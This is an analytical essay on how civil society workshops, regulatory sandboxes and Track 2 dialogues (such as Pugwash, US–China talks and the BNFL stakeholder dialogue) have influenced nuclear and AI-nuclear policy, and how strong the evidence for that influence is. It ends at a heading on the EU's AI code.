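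The standing channel does not seem to exist yet. The December 2025 meeting continued the conversation, and in January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said its future work might include sharing more information and testing AI models without using secret information. But in May 2026, Zarka was still recommending at an IAEA conference on computer security that people set up informal channels (VCDNP, 2026). There is also no public sign of the standing working group.

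The IAEA has increased its work on AI, but the workshops probably did not cause this. In April 2025 Case Lackner and Zarka wrote that the agency was already holding technical meetings and drafting documents on the subject. The IAEA approved a research project on the computer security of nuclear AI on 30 April 2025, 13 days after the VCDNP launched its report. An agency that works by consensus is unlikely to have conceived and approved a project in that time. The VCDNP has good access to the IAEA, since Case Lackner used to work there and served as scientific secretary of its guidance committee. The VCDNP's ideas could plausibly reach IAEA guidance this way, but nobody has shown that any have.

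The claim that officials heard the VCDNP's conclusions comes close to level 2 on the scale of evidence, though most of the evidence that they attended comes from the VCDNP and its partners. The claim that the workshops changed a rule does not reach level 1, because even the VCDNP does not make it. The VCDNP's evidence that participants learned something is a few remarks it chose to publish, such as one attendee's comment that the January workshop had shown how complex the issue was.

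### Workshops on AI and nuclear weapons

Secrecy is even tighter around NC3, the systems for nuclear warning and command. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US non-profit, therefore based its workshop on hypothetical future scenarios. On 10 April 2025, it brought 60 officials, technical experts and civil society specialists to Washington to discuss how AI might change these systems over the next five years.

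IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) describes four hypothetical worlds, including an AI arms race and a stable world in which humans keep control. The worlds differ in how much AI the nuclear systems contain, what rules apply to it and how closely people supervise it. In each world, groups considered using AI to warn of an attack, advise decision-makers and adjust targets. Officials could discuss invented worlds in detail without disclosing how the real systems work.

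IST attracted people who could act on what they heard, including the Pentagon's director for NC3, the head of the US Air Force's NC3 division, and people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir. IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, said its work had revealed serious disconnects. Military purchasing could not keep up with innovation, and NC3 operators were reluctant to add powerful new tools because they distrusted them and doubted the quality of the data.

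In December 2025, eight months after the workshop, IST's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) announced an executive committee and four working groups, on competition over AI, views from around the world, technical trends, and norms. IST intends the groups' work for the Pentagon, the US military command in charge of nuclear forces, the National Security Council, other nuclear-armed governments and AI companies. It has also started a training programme for mid-career security professionals, and Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* recounts the first group's week in the San Francisco Bay Area. This is more follow-up than most workshops get, but IST has not announced any changes in how anyone runs NC3.

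IST also concluded from the workshop that stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions, and that people from the policy, military and technical fields need war games designed for AI in NC3. Its third conclusion was that no existing framework credibly covers how to certify military AI. A day of discussing invented worlds can show what participants fear and where they disagree, but establishing that no adequate framework exists would require examining the existing ones individually.

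The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank founded in 1945 by scientists from the atomic bomb project, held a similar event in Washington on 10 February 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which also publishes the AI Safety Index, paid for it. More than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and philanthropy took part, and a senator and a member of the House of Representatives gave their views. Participants received two background papers beforehand.

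According to FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants sorted possible uses of AI in the nuclear weapons system into eight groups, such as maintenance, communications and advice to leaders. They saw less risk in uses such as research and extreme risk in some uses close to a launch decision. One panellist argued that slowness can be valuable in a crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy. This conflicts with the usual military argument for AI, that it speeds things up.

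Several speakers at the FAS event said that policymakers often do not know enough about AI models to write precise rules, and that developers often do not know enough about nuclear operations to predict how their models would behave there. FAS advises judging the risk only after specifying the system, its function and the role that people keep. This is sensible because an AI tool that schedules missile maintenance needs quite different rules from one that interprets radar warnings. Participants also wanted the government to test people and AI working together, because a model that performs well alone may still mislead its users.

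FAS then proposed policies, including regular exchanges between government, developers, laboratories and the military. It drew them from the discussion and its own analysis, and stated that participants did not necessarily endorse them. These terms make it easier for officials to attend, but readers cannot tell whether most participants supported a proposal or FAS staff added it afterwards.

The VCDNP, IST and FAS all found that nuclear and AI specialists do not understand each other well enough, and all proposed further meetings or communication channels. Because the three had different funders and discussed different parts of the nuclear field, their agreement is some evidence that the gap exists. It is little evidence that more meetings would help, since an organisation that holds workshops would probably recommend more of them whether or not its own had worked.

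### Exercises run by regulators

Regulators can also work together on AI without help from a civil society group. In September 2024 the American, Canadian and British nuclear regulators published a joint paper on principles for developing AI for nuclear use. The Stimson Center's *Atoms and Algorithms* (2025) describes an hour-long public webinar that the center and the VCDNP hosted the following February with a representative of each regulator. The webinar could make the joint paper better known, but it came too late to influence the paper's content.

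The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body within the OECD, has a project called RegLab. It is a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies explore a new technology together before anyone seeks approval to use it. Regulators or technical institutes from Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States take part. Public bodies support the project, which will run four exercises by August 2027.

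Participants in a RegLab exercise start with a problem and turn it into a use case, a description of one specific use of the technology. They then write a mock version of the argument an operator would have to make to a regulator, covering safety, security, environmental protection and safeguards (checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons). Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants in the first exercise examined this material in depth over two workshops.

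About 30 regulators, operators, vendors and technologists attended one of these workshops, in Toronto in October 2025. They discussed an AI system that monitors a plant's sensors for unusual behaviour. OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* lists the system's purposes, which included detecting faults early, planning maintenance and justifying operation closer to the plant's limits. Such detail makes a discussion more useful because a regulator might readily accept a system that gives extra warning of faults, but should demand much stronger evidence if the operator wants to use it to justify a smaller safety margin.

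OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* summarises the findings, which are correspondingly specific. Participants decided that when a failure could seriously affect safety, a plant needs several independent layers of protection, even if the AI system can explain its outputs. They also concluded that operators must show that the data behind a system are accurate and representative, not just plentiful. Participants in the VCDNP's October workshop reached similar views on both points, but they did not work through a particular system to see what evidence a regulator would accept.

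The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has run its own sandboxes, first with the Environment Agency in 2023 and then in a seven-month project on AI that interprets images and video. More than 20 people from ten organisations took part in the seven-month project, and the industry partners included the company building the Hinkley Point C power station. ONR (2026) says that the findings are not a formal regulatory position and that an independent team will make any later decisions about real systems. ONR is also finishing a handbook, investing in more training for inspectors and planning a formal review after a year.

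None of this proves that sandboxes work better than the VCDNP's workshops. RegLab's participants called its method logical and effective, but participants' satisfaction is weak evidence that an exercise works, whoever hosts it. The first exercise ended by recommending more working groups, much as the civil society workshops did. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project* also states that the exercises are not a way to change regulation permanently and do not imply that regulators endorse a technology. However, the sandboxes' findings can be put into practice more directly, because RegLab's members plan to take them to their national and international technical committees, and ONR can train its own inspectors.

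### What a civil society host adds

For installed AI, a general workshop may offer wealthy countries with experienced regulators little that a sandbox could not. Their regulators can already summon the operators, examine a realistic case and use what they learn. *International RegLab Project* (Smeatham and Sefta, 2025) lists the use of AI in developing safety and security cases among the topics for 2026 and 2027. A RegLab exercise on that topic could test whether reviewers catch errors planted in AI-written drafts, which would address the disagreement between the AI Now Institute and the nuclear companies about AI in licensing.

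Civil society groups have a clearer role as workshop hosts when the aim is to prevent misuse, because nuclear regulators have authority over plants but not over AI developers. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration worked together without a host, but most countries have neither a frontier developer nor a nuclear weapons agency.

Civil society hosts can also include countries that official projects leave out. RegLab's members come from seven rich countries with established nuclear industries. The VCDNP had African and South American regulators comment on its October 2025 conclusions. Many regulators in those regions have small staffs and no frontier AI developer nearby, so a meeting in Vienna may be their best chance to question someone who knows the technology. They probably have more to gain from a workshop than American or British regulators.

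An independent host should also help operators speak openly, since they may say less in front of a regulator that controls their licences. The VCDNP benefits less from this than it could because regulators often attend its workshops. ONR addresses the same problem by keeping its sandbox separate from the team that will make later decisions. A civil society host could go further by holding some sessions for operators alone, then giving regulators an anonymised summary.

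Civil society hosts mainly lack access to real systems and the power to make anyone act. That power is harder to replace, but they can partly make up for the lack of access by borrowing RegLab's method. The VCDNP and the Frontier Model Forum could invent a nuclear plant, write fictional documents about it and work through a mock security case. Developers could then test whether their models reveal too much about the plant without endangering a real one, and the nuclear experts could judge which answers would matter. This would also help with the Forum's aim of testing models without classified information.

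### A better test of whether workshops work

Attendance lists and reports cannot show whether a workshop improved anyone's decisions. If a workshop has more interested regulators than places, its host could find out more with a small experiment. The VCDNP, for example, has run two-day workshops with about 20 places. It could reserve ten for national regulators, invite 20 regulators to apply and choose ten by lot. The others would form a comparison group and get places a year later. The VCDNP could still choose the speakers and technical experts itself.

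Before the workshop, all 20 regulators would complete the same written exercise. They might read an invented plant's application to use an AI system to search its maintenance records, then list what they would ask the operator. Markers who did not know who was attending would score the answers against a list that nuclear and AI experts had agreed beforehand. The regulators would also answer factual yes-or-no questions, such as whether their inspectors ask about AI tools and whether they have a contact at an AI developer. These answers would reveal little that is sensitive. All 20 would repeat the exercise, with a different invented plant, a month after the workshop and again after a year.

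The comparison group matters because interest in AI is rising everywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 regulators in total attend two workshops while 20 others wait. At the start, inspectors from four regulators in each group ask about AI tools. A year later, inspectors from 11 regulators in the first group and eight in the second do. If the host looked only at the first group, it would credit the workshops with seven changes. But four regulators in the second group changed without attending, so the best estimate of the workshops' effect is three.

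Chance alone could easily produce a difference of three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (55% against 40%), the host would need about 170 regulators in each group, which is impossible because there are fewer than 340 countries. Scores on the written exercise are more practical because they carry more information than a yes or no. If the workshop raised the average score by 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how much regulators' scores typically vary), about 25 regulators in each group would be enough. The host could reach that number with three workshops, but it would have to include countries that have research reactors but no nuclear power plants, or accept several people from the same regulator.

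Better scores would show that regulators had learned something, but wouldn't show whether plants had become safer. For each regulator that had changed a rule or inspection practice within a year, an evaluator could ask when work on the change began and which documents staff had used. Regulators in the comparison group could also read the published report, so the experiment would measure the value of attending the workshop but not that of the report.

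A host that cannot choose participants at random could compare them with similar regulators that did not attend. This comparison would provide weaker evidence, because the regulators that accept an invitation may already be the most interested in AI. ONR's planned review shows that a follow-up after a year is realistic, although ONR has announced no comparison group. If the questions in its June 2026 workshop survey are suitable, the VCDNP could start by sending the survey in June 2027 to the same people and to some regulators who did not attend.

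## Unofficial talks between experts from rival states

Experts from rival states meet while their governments may be preparing to fight, whereas regulators and AI developers at a workshop mostly want the same thing, even if they may misunderstand each other. In Track 2 dialogue, participants hold no government post, though many once did or now advise people who do. In Track 1.5 dialogue, serving officials also attend in a personal capacity.

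Unofficial participants can test an idea without committing their governments. If a diplomat proposes a limit on a weapon, the other side can treat it as an offer and ask for more. A retired general who proposes the same limit learns how the other side might react, and his government can disown him if the reaction is bad.

Participants can also clarify what terms mean before negotiators need to use them. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that in China "NC3" refers mainly to the software of nuclear command systems. The US definition covers the whole infrastructure for warning, planning, decision-making and directing forces. Two delegations could therefore agree to limit AI in NC3 while meaning different systems.

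Governments sometimes need unofficial experts because they cannot agree on whose officials should advise them. Before the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit, negotiators could not agree on a government to brief them about nuclear terrorism. Bunn and Roth report that the Dutch hosts instead arranged a briefing by a joint team of American and Russian non-government experts. One of the two presenters was a Harvard colleague of Bunn and Roth, but the presentation is on record, so the claim that officials received the team's work is sound.

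### Getting ideas back to governments

Even a good discussion achieves little if its ideas reach only the participants. In *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a study for RAND, Dalia Dassa Kaye divides the process of influencing policy into three stages. In "socialisation", a small group of influential people learns to think differently about security and about the other side. In "filtering", their ideas spread to parliaments, the media and citizens' groups. In "policy adjustment", governments change what they do. The stages can overlap or come in a different order.

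In the Middle East, about 750 people took part in such dialogues during the 1990s, roughly 200 of them from the military. Kaye found that many came to share a vocabulary of arms control, but their ideas largely failed to spread beyond the participants. Arab participants who argued publicly for cooperation with Israel took a risk, and Israelis suspected that cooperative proposals would look weak. Some participants had no influence at home, and some left thinking worse of their adversary. Violence makes all of this harder, so unofficial channels are hardest to set up when governments most need them.

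Unofficial talks look more successful in South Asia, where India and Pakistan adopted several measures that experts had first discussed in unofficial meetings, including advance notice of ballistic missile tests and military exercises. But this mainly shows that the discussions came first. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed an agreement to notify each other of missile launches, so Indian and Pakistani officials could have copied the idea without the unofficial talks.

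Ideas can also reach government when a participant takes office. A Pakistani general who had attended several dialogues later became ambassador to Washington. Kaye advises organisers to consider inviting people hostile to the process, since some may later hold important posts.

Most organisers of unofficial talks seem to leave their influence on official policy to chance. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, listed 79 unofficial Israeli–Palestinian projects from 1992 to 2004 and interviewed many of the people who ran them. The organisers took great care over whom to invite, but most had only vague ideas about how those people would change anything, and few showed much interest in how official decisions were made. The most direct ways of influencing the official talks were to contact the negotiators and mediators, and to get participants into the talks themselves, often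 as advisers. One Israeli group lobbied the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000, and the mediators tried some of its ideas in the negotiations, though the summit failed.

Even direct access is not enough. Çuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, compared four projects on water and Jerusalem. They affected how the negotiations ran more than what the two sides agreed. In the one case where ideas reached the outcome, the organisers had passed them on effectively, the negotiators were open to outside information, and political leaders wanted a result. Transfer worked badly when ideas or people reached only one side's negotiating team. One success is too few to prove that these are the right conditions, but they seem plausible, and organisers control only the first. A well-run dialogue can therefore fail for reasons its organisers can't control,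 and good timing may make a mediocre one look effective.

### Pugwash and missile defence

The most famous Track 2 dialogue began in 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs then held regular meetings between scientists from both sides of the Cold War and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The best-studied claim for their influence concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against nuclear missiles. The treaty allowed each country to protect only two sites, reduced to one in 1974.

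American scientists made two arguments for limiting missile defences, an idea many Soviet experts initially thought perverse. First, the cheapest way to counter a missile shield is to build enough warheads to overwhelm it, so defences would speed up the arms race. Second, a shield would work better against weakened retaliation from an enemy that had already been hit than against a full attack, so each side would be tempted to strike first in a crisis.

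Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traced this way of thinking to a community of American scientists and strategists whose ideas entered US policy and then spread to the Soviet Union. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) used Soviet archives to reconstruct how the ideas reached Moscow. In his account, American scientists persuaded Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and related meetings, and those colleagues then persuaded Soviet leaders.

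Much of the persuasion took place in smaller groups. In *Communicators in the Cold War*, Kubbig (1996) stresses the role of a US–Soviet study group that grew out of a proposal at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 to 1975. Kubbig jointly credits the conferences and the study group with radically changing the Soviet leadership's position on missile defence. He thinks the large conferences were too unwieldy to have done this alone.

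*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Rani, 2022) tested Evangelista's account step by step. The evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds is fairly good, but the evidence gets weaker at each step closer to the Kremlin. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with Americans. This evidence comes partly from two American scientists who met him before and after, and who may have liked to think that they had convinced him. Some other Soviet citizens turned against missile defence after reading American arguments or thinking about the problem themselves, but they were unusually independent.

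Soviet scientists also had ways to reach the leadership, through personal contacts and the Academy of Sciences. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group in December 1967. But there is hardly any record of scientists making the stability argument directly to the leaders. Soviet officials later used the argument in talks with the Americans, but they could have learned it from American officials, or repeated it only because the Americans liked it.

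It is hard to establish why the Soviet leaders agreed to the treaty. Leonid Brezhnev wanted an arms control success, and by the time of the negotiations his advisers may have concluded that missile defences would not work. In that case, the leaders were giving up almost nothing and did not need the scientists' argument to persuade them. If they still had hopes for the technology, they needed a reason to abandon it, and the argument could have been decisive. Rani considers the two possibilities about equally likely, yet still calls the treaty an example of a big win for Track 2. On those odds, the chance that Pugwash was decisive is at most about a half, and probably somewhat lower, since American officials might have persuaded the Soviet leaders without it. Even that chance would be remarkable for a series of scientific meetings, although Rani also thinks that the limits on defences turned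 out to be a side issue in slowing the arms race.

In a 1972 report, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group gave Pugwash much more credit, listing six agreements that he believed had resulted from its proposals, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention (quoted in Evangelista 2023, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*). He was trying to justify further state support for the group, so his list is about as reliable as any other annual report to a funder. He also wrote that participants could "unofficially inform those government bodies" that handled the same problems. This description is more useful because it confirms that the Soviet side expected its scientists to report back.

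The claim that Soviet officials received the scientists' ideas reaches level 2 on the scale of evidence. The claim that these ideas changed the Soviet position comes close to level 3. Researchers have traced the case and tested other explanations, but they lack testimony from the leaders who made the decision.

### Governments that steer their scientists

Pugwash participants were supposed to speak as individuals, but many did not. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) covers several essays, including Gordon Barrett's study of the Chinese delegation. The Communist Party chose the delegates more for political reliability than for scientific knowledge, told them what to say and questioned them when they came home. China stopped attending in 1964, the year of its first nuclear test. The Soviet authorities likewise decided who could travel from Eastern Europe.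 In 1969 the Czechoslovak group begged the organisers not to discuss the Soviet invasion of its country. The organisers refused, and the group's participation ended.

John Krige, one of the reviewers, objects that Western governments had strategies too. Jerome Wiesner, a US presidential science adviser, needed no instructions because he could be relied on to express views already held in Washington. In the early 1960s the State Department also barred members of one official advisory board from holding separate meetings with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

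Government steering weakens the claim that Pugwash was independent, but it does not show that Pugwash had no influence. A government that questions its scientists after every meeting also hears what the other side told them. Evangelista argues that a KGB agent in the Soviet delegation could have reported directly to the top leadership, which would have made him an efficient channel for American ideas. The bigger danger is that a government sends people only to spread its own message and ignores what they learn. Barrett thinks China did this, using the conferences to improve its image while it built a bomb.

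Other historians are more cautious about influence in general. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) write in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* that Pugwash arguably shaped the climate of opinion and may have affected policy directly, but they warn that many relevant records are still classified. Lodovica Clavarino notes that the essays they edited do not fully address Pugwash's effect on nuclear policy. In a book on Pugwash's recent history, Christiansen and Simonen (2025) refer in passing to the small organisation's "modest impact on world politics", without discussing the evidence on the 1972 treaty. So the sceptics have shown that governments often controlled the participants, but they have not refuted Evangelista's case.

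### Nuclear security talks with China

Unofficial talks with China are still subject to state control. The Chinese and US governments have designated NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association to lead non-government dialogue on nuclear security. The association's ties to the Foreign Ministry limit its independence but give it direct access to officials. NTI has co-sponsored dialogues in China for years, including tabletop exercises in which former senior officials from both countries worked through invented scenarios.

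Bunn and Roth's own team at Harvard took a more technical approach. It published reports on China's nuclear security, some with Chinese colleagues, and held workshops in China on subjects that the official talks had not yet covered in detail. At one workshop, an American who ran mock attacks at a major US nuclear site met Chinese experts who had considered holding such exercises only at training centres. They argued about whether to test working facilities and how to keep them safe during the tests.

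Bunn and Roth write that some of the ideas from the reports and workshops "appear to be incorporated" in a draft revision of China's nuclear security regulations. Their two examples are a requirement for regular mock attacks and a national design basis threat, which is an official description of the attackers that every site must be able to stop.

The caution in the wording is justified, because China could have found both ideas elsewhere. The IAEA's 2011 recommendations on physical protection already included them. The US and Chinese governments were also cooperating officially, and opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing in 2016. The claim of influence therefore stays at level 1 for now. Earlier drafts would help test it. If a draft from before the workshops already required mock attacks, the workshops did not introduce the idea. If the requirement first appeared soon after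 the workshops and specified working facilities, the point in dispute, Harvard's claim would be much stronger.

### Talks about AI

Organisers have since applied the same method to AI. From 2022 to 2024, experts from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) discussed AI in nuclear command systems. *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, a brief by the Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, draws on these meetings. It proposes that the five governments make joint political declarations, accept human control as a principle, and hold regular technical meetings as well as meetings of senior leaders at least every two years. Each country would also audit the AI in its own nuclear systems and build in fail-safes.

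Keeping Russian and Western experts talking during the war in Ukraine was an achievement. But the summary of the brief, which the Future of Life Institute published in February 2025, does not name any government that has taken up a proposal. It also does not name the participants, so outsiders cannot judge how close the participants were to officials, which the research on transfer suggests is crucial.

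American and Chinese experts have met through several other channels. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and security in 2019. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which started in Britain in October 2023, brought together prominent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024 they proposed several "red lines", including one that no AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. This red line concerns the misuse of frontier AI, which is a separate problem from the use of AI in a country's own nuclear forces.

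*From nuclear stability to AI safety* (Jones, 2025) urges nuclear experts to invite AI company staff to Track 1.5 and Track 2 meetings. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had already met Chinese experts privately in Geneva twice during 2023, the Financial Times reported in January 2024. Company staff can explain what current models do, which former diplomats usually cannot. But company staff also have commercial interests in export controls and regulation, so a government may discount what they report.

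Pugwash's limited success may be hard to repeat with China. Evangelista notes that Soviet and American experts had very few other contacts, which made their meetings special, whereas Americans and Chinese meet often. Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them unusual access, and it is unclear whether China's leaders do the same. Arms limits also appealed to the Soviet Union because its economy was weakening and it had rough nuclear parity with the United States, while China has a growing economy and a smaller arsenal.

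### The 2024 statement on human control

On 16 November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and jointly affirmed for the first time that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Several unofficial dialogues had discussed AI and security before then and may have contributed to this statement, though the timing alone does not prove it.

| Date | Event | Type |
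|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Brookings and Tsinghua begin their dialogue | Unofficial |
| 2022 | Experts from the five powers begin to meet | Unofficial |
| October 2022 | The US government commits itself to keeping a human "in the loop" on nuclear use | Official |
| May 2024 | A US official publicly asks China and Russia to make the same commitment, and US and Chinese officials discuss AI in Geneva | Official |
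| November 2024 | Biden and Xi make their statement | Official |
| February 2025 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its brief | Unofficial |

The statement matched existing US policy on human control, and Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022. It is less clear why China agreed. Unofficial talks could have helped, for example by convincing Chinese experts that the Americans were not setting a trap. But US officials were also asking for the commitment directly, and China gave up little if it had no plan to let a machine launch its weapons.

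The order of events hardly helps to decide between these explanations. By 2024 there were so many dialogues on AI that almost any official statement on the subject would have followed one, whether or not the dialogues influenced it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The February 2025 brief came too late to influence the statement. The meetings behind it could have done so, but the institute does not claim in its summary that they did, so this link does not reach even level 1.

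Better evidence could come from either government. A Chinese official might say where the proposal came from, or a memo might show that an expert reported from a dialogue shortly before Beijing changed its position. An unusual phrase that participants drafted and the leaders later used would also help, since coincidence would be unlikely. "Human control" was already common in official documents, so the leaders' use of it doesn't point to any particular dialogue.

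The joint statement is also narrower than the US commitment of 2022, which covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The joint statement covers only the decision itself, so a leader could make that decision personally while relying on an AI system that had wrongly reported an attack.

Su and colleagues found in October 2025 that states still had not defined which actions must remain under human oversight. Some states take oversight to mean that a person must approve each step ("human in the loop"), and others that a person supervises the system and can intervene ("human on the loop"). SIPRI, an independent research institute in Stockholm, produced the report with German government funding. The report suggests that nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising. It recommends starting with small, achievable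 goals and names existing forums where states could discuss them.

Experts meeting unofficially could do some of this work before governments are ready to. Su and colleagues describe three uses of AI, which are warning of attacks, adjusting targets and advising decision-makers. For each use, the experts could write down what a person must check and how long the check would take. They would need only invented systems, like those used at IST's April 2025 workshop. Few organisers agree at the outset which official on each side will receive the result, but the research on Israeli–Palestinian talks suggests that they should. If only Washington has an official ready to receive it, the organisers should probably delay the meeting until Beijing does too.

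## Taking part in official rule-making and speaking for those affected

Official rule-making gives civil society groups a more direct way to get ideas to officials than unofficial talks do, but the officials who run the process decide how much say each group gets. Officials often call this involvement stakeholder engagement, meaning an organised way for people who are affected by a decision, or have relevant expertise, to influence it. The term covers four quite different positions.

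| Position | What a group can do | What it can usefully bring | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Learn what officials decided and why | Public pressure, if it objects | Residents who hear about the alert level at a nearby nuclear site |
| Consulted | Comment on a draft, which officials may ignore | Expertise and testimony from affected people | Written comments on the EU's AI code |
| Given a seat | Join the discussion and answer objections | Draft text, and expertise when a question comes up | The British Nuclear Fuels security working group |
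| Given a vote | Help to decide the result | All of these, plus its consent | Workers' delegates at the International Labour Organization |

Hardly any civil society groups can vote on security rules. Governments can reasonably argue that they are accountable for the results and that think tanks are unelected. But outsiders can vote at the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, where each country has two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, each with a vote.

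Draft text can provide unusually clear evidence of a group's influence, because anyone can compare the group's wording with what officials adopted. Bunn and Roth say that civil society groups drafted most of a joint pledge on minimising highly enriched uranium at the nuclear security summits. They also credit the World Institute for Nuclear Security with a commitment that staff responsible for security be "demonstrably competent". Both claims are currently at level 1 on the scale of evidence, but dated drafts could confirm or refute them.

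### The British Nuclear Fuels dialogue

British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL) was the state-owned company that ran Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England that held about 80 tonnes of plutonium. In 1998, after years of hostile press coverage, it invited its critics to talk. The University of Manchester's *BNFL National Stakeholder Dialogue* (2020) calls the resulting dialogue, which lasted until 2004, the biggest exercise of its kind in the UK's nuclear sector, and probably in the world.

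*An Evaluation of the BNFL National Stakeholder Dialogue* (CAG Consultants, 2004) reports that more than 100 people attended the dialogue's first workshop. They came from BNFL, its workforce and customers, government, regulators, local councils and environmental groups. The Environment Council, an independent charity that took no position on nuclear questions, ran the dialogue, and BNFL paid for it. Smaller working groups studied subjects such as waste, plutonium and security, and took their reports to the main group for approval.

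Participants could discuss BNFL's decisions but not vote on them, since the dialogue's stated aim was only to "inform" those decisions. CAG Consultants found that some participants thought they were giving the company information, while others mistakenly thought they were making policy for it.

BNFL also lacked the power to settle some of the most important questions. In 2003 the plutonium group published a study of nearly 200 pages that proposed turning plutonium into a stable solid, preferably a ceramic, whereas BNFL preferred to use it in reactor fuel. The choice depended on government policy, but a minister had already told Parliament that evaluating the dialogue's reports was up to BNFL, not his department (Hansard, 2002). Lowry (2003), a consultant who took part, recounts that participants presented the study to the prime minister's industry adviser. A few months later, Tony Blair told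 an MP that he was not aware of receiving any representations on the subject.

Several environmental groups, including Greenpeace, left the dialogue to focus on campaigning. The organisers partly filled the gap with "reflectors", who presented a sector's general views without a mandate from any organisation in it. The remaining participants thought this worked well. But a reflector can misjudge what the absent groups would accept, and those groups cannot replace the reflector because they did not appoint them. Some participants told CAG Consultants that the departures had made the dialogue less legitimate.

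### What the security group could not see

The dialogue's security working group met nine times between September 2003 and November 2004, usually for two days. Of its 16 listed members, four came from BNFL, including security director Roger Howsley. Two came from the regulator, the Office for Civil Nuclear Security (OCNS), and two represented trade unions. Most of the other eight were campaigners or independent experts, including Lowry and Paul Leventhal of the Nuclear Control Institute.

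The Environment Council's *Security Working Group* (2004) describes how the group's members first listed the features of an ideal security system for any hazardous site. They considered what the public would want to know, what government and industry could safely reveal, and what a terrorist would try to find out. British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) and the Office for Civil Nuclear Security (OCNS) then described the existing arrangements. The group wrote a recommendation wherever these fell short of the ideal, 60 in all.

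The members visited Sellafield and received limited classified briefings, but they could not see the UK's design basis threat, so they could not judge whether the defences would stop the attackers it described. The group acknowledged that it had to take the official account largely on trust. Some members thought the group should have focused on testing the system's strength instead of discussing public confidence.

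Because of this limit, many of the recommendations concern who is responsible for what, how much to publish and who pays, which outsiders can examine without secret information. The group also made some practical recommendations. It noticed that the same police force supplied the commander, the attackers and the defenders in security exercises, so it asked BNFL and OCNS to consider using independent attackers. It also wanted BNFL to consider security when choosing where to put new buildings.

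The members could not agree on other questions. Some thought a ship proposed for carrying plutonium fuel within Europe was much more vulnerable than those used for voyages to Japan, while others were satisfied with it. They also disagreed about how bad a successful attack on a site might be. The group proposed a two-tier system for such disputes, in which some members would get security clearance and examine classified information. This could have worked, though the members without clearance would still have had to trust those who had it.

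### What BNFL and the regulator did

BNFL had promised to carry out the recommendations it agreed with and could fund, to lobby for those outside its control, and to explain any refusal. According to The Environment Council's *Recommendations Monitoring Group* (2005), BNFL supported 21 recommendations for its own action, subject to funding, and agreed with another 36 that were for others to carry out. It wanted to consider two more.

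Agreement did not always lead to much change. By spring 2005, BNFL had changed its security assessments to include the results of exercises, and its assessors were to attend them. It had briefed senior designers on security when siting buildings, but had not yet made this a formal policy. It had no money that year for the computer simulations of attacks that the group wanted. It had not started the recommended review of how other security agencies test their systems, and it thought the two-tier system unlikely in the near future. BNFL was also asked to add security questions to its polls of the public and stakeholders, but it commissioned a poll of business journalists instead.

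OCNS answered 28 recommendations. It accepted 21 (some with conditions), rejected five and said two were outside its control. Here too, acceptance could mean very little. OCNS accepted a request to brief people in countries along the route of nuclear shipments, then added that it would probably decline most invitations. It rejected a call to publish as much as possible of the design basis threat, "as is done in the United States", because no country it knew of published the whole document, but it was studying whether to publish a version of its own.

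Bunn and Roth report that Howsley put some of the dialogue's ideas into practice and that BNFL's security improved as a result. They do not list the ideas, but the change to the security assessments was probably one of them. The claim that BNFL used the group's work reaches level 2 because the company's response confirms it. Howsley had some reason to speak well of the dialogue, since he sat on the group and his company paid for it. BNFL also reported good progress on an indicator for comparing the costs and benefits of security measures, but the group deserves less credit for this because BNFL was already developing the indicator before the group reported.

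The timing made follow-up harder. The final report came out in December 2004, and in April 2005 a new public body, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, took ownership of BNFL's sites. The participants who were monitoring the recommendations had only until the end of March. They collected replies from almost every organisation they had written to, decided there was no time for a detailed analysis, and disbanded. CAG Consultants had already found that few participants could point to a measurable effect, partly because nobody had recorded a baseline. A small fund to check the 60 recommendations again after two years would have produced much better evidence.

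### The EU's code of practice for AI

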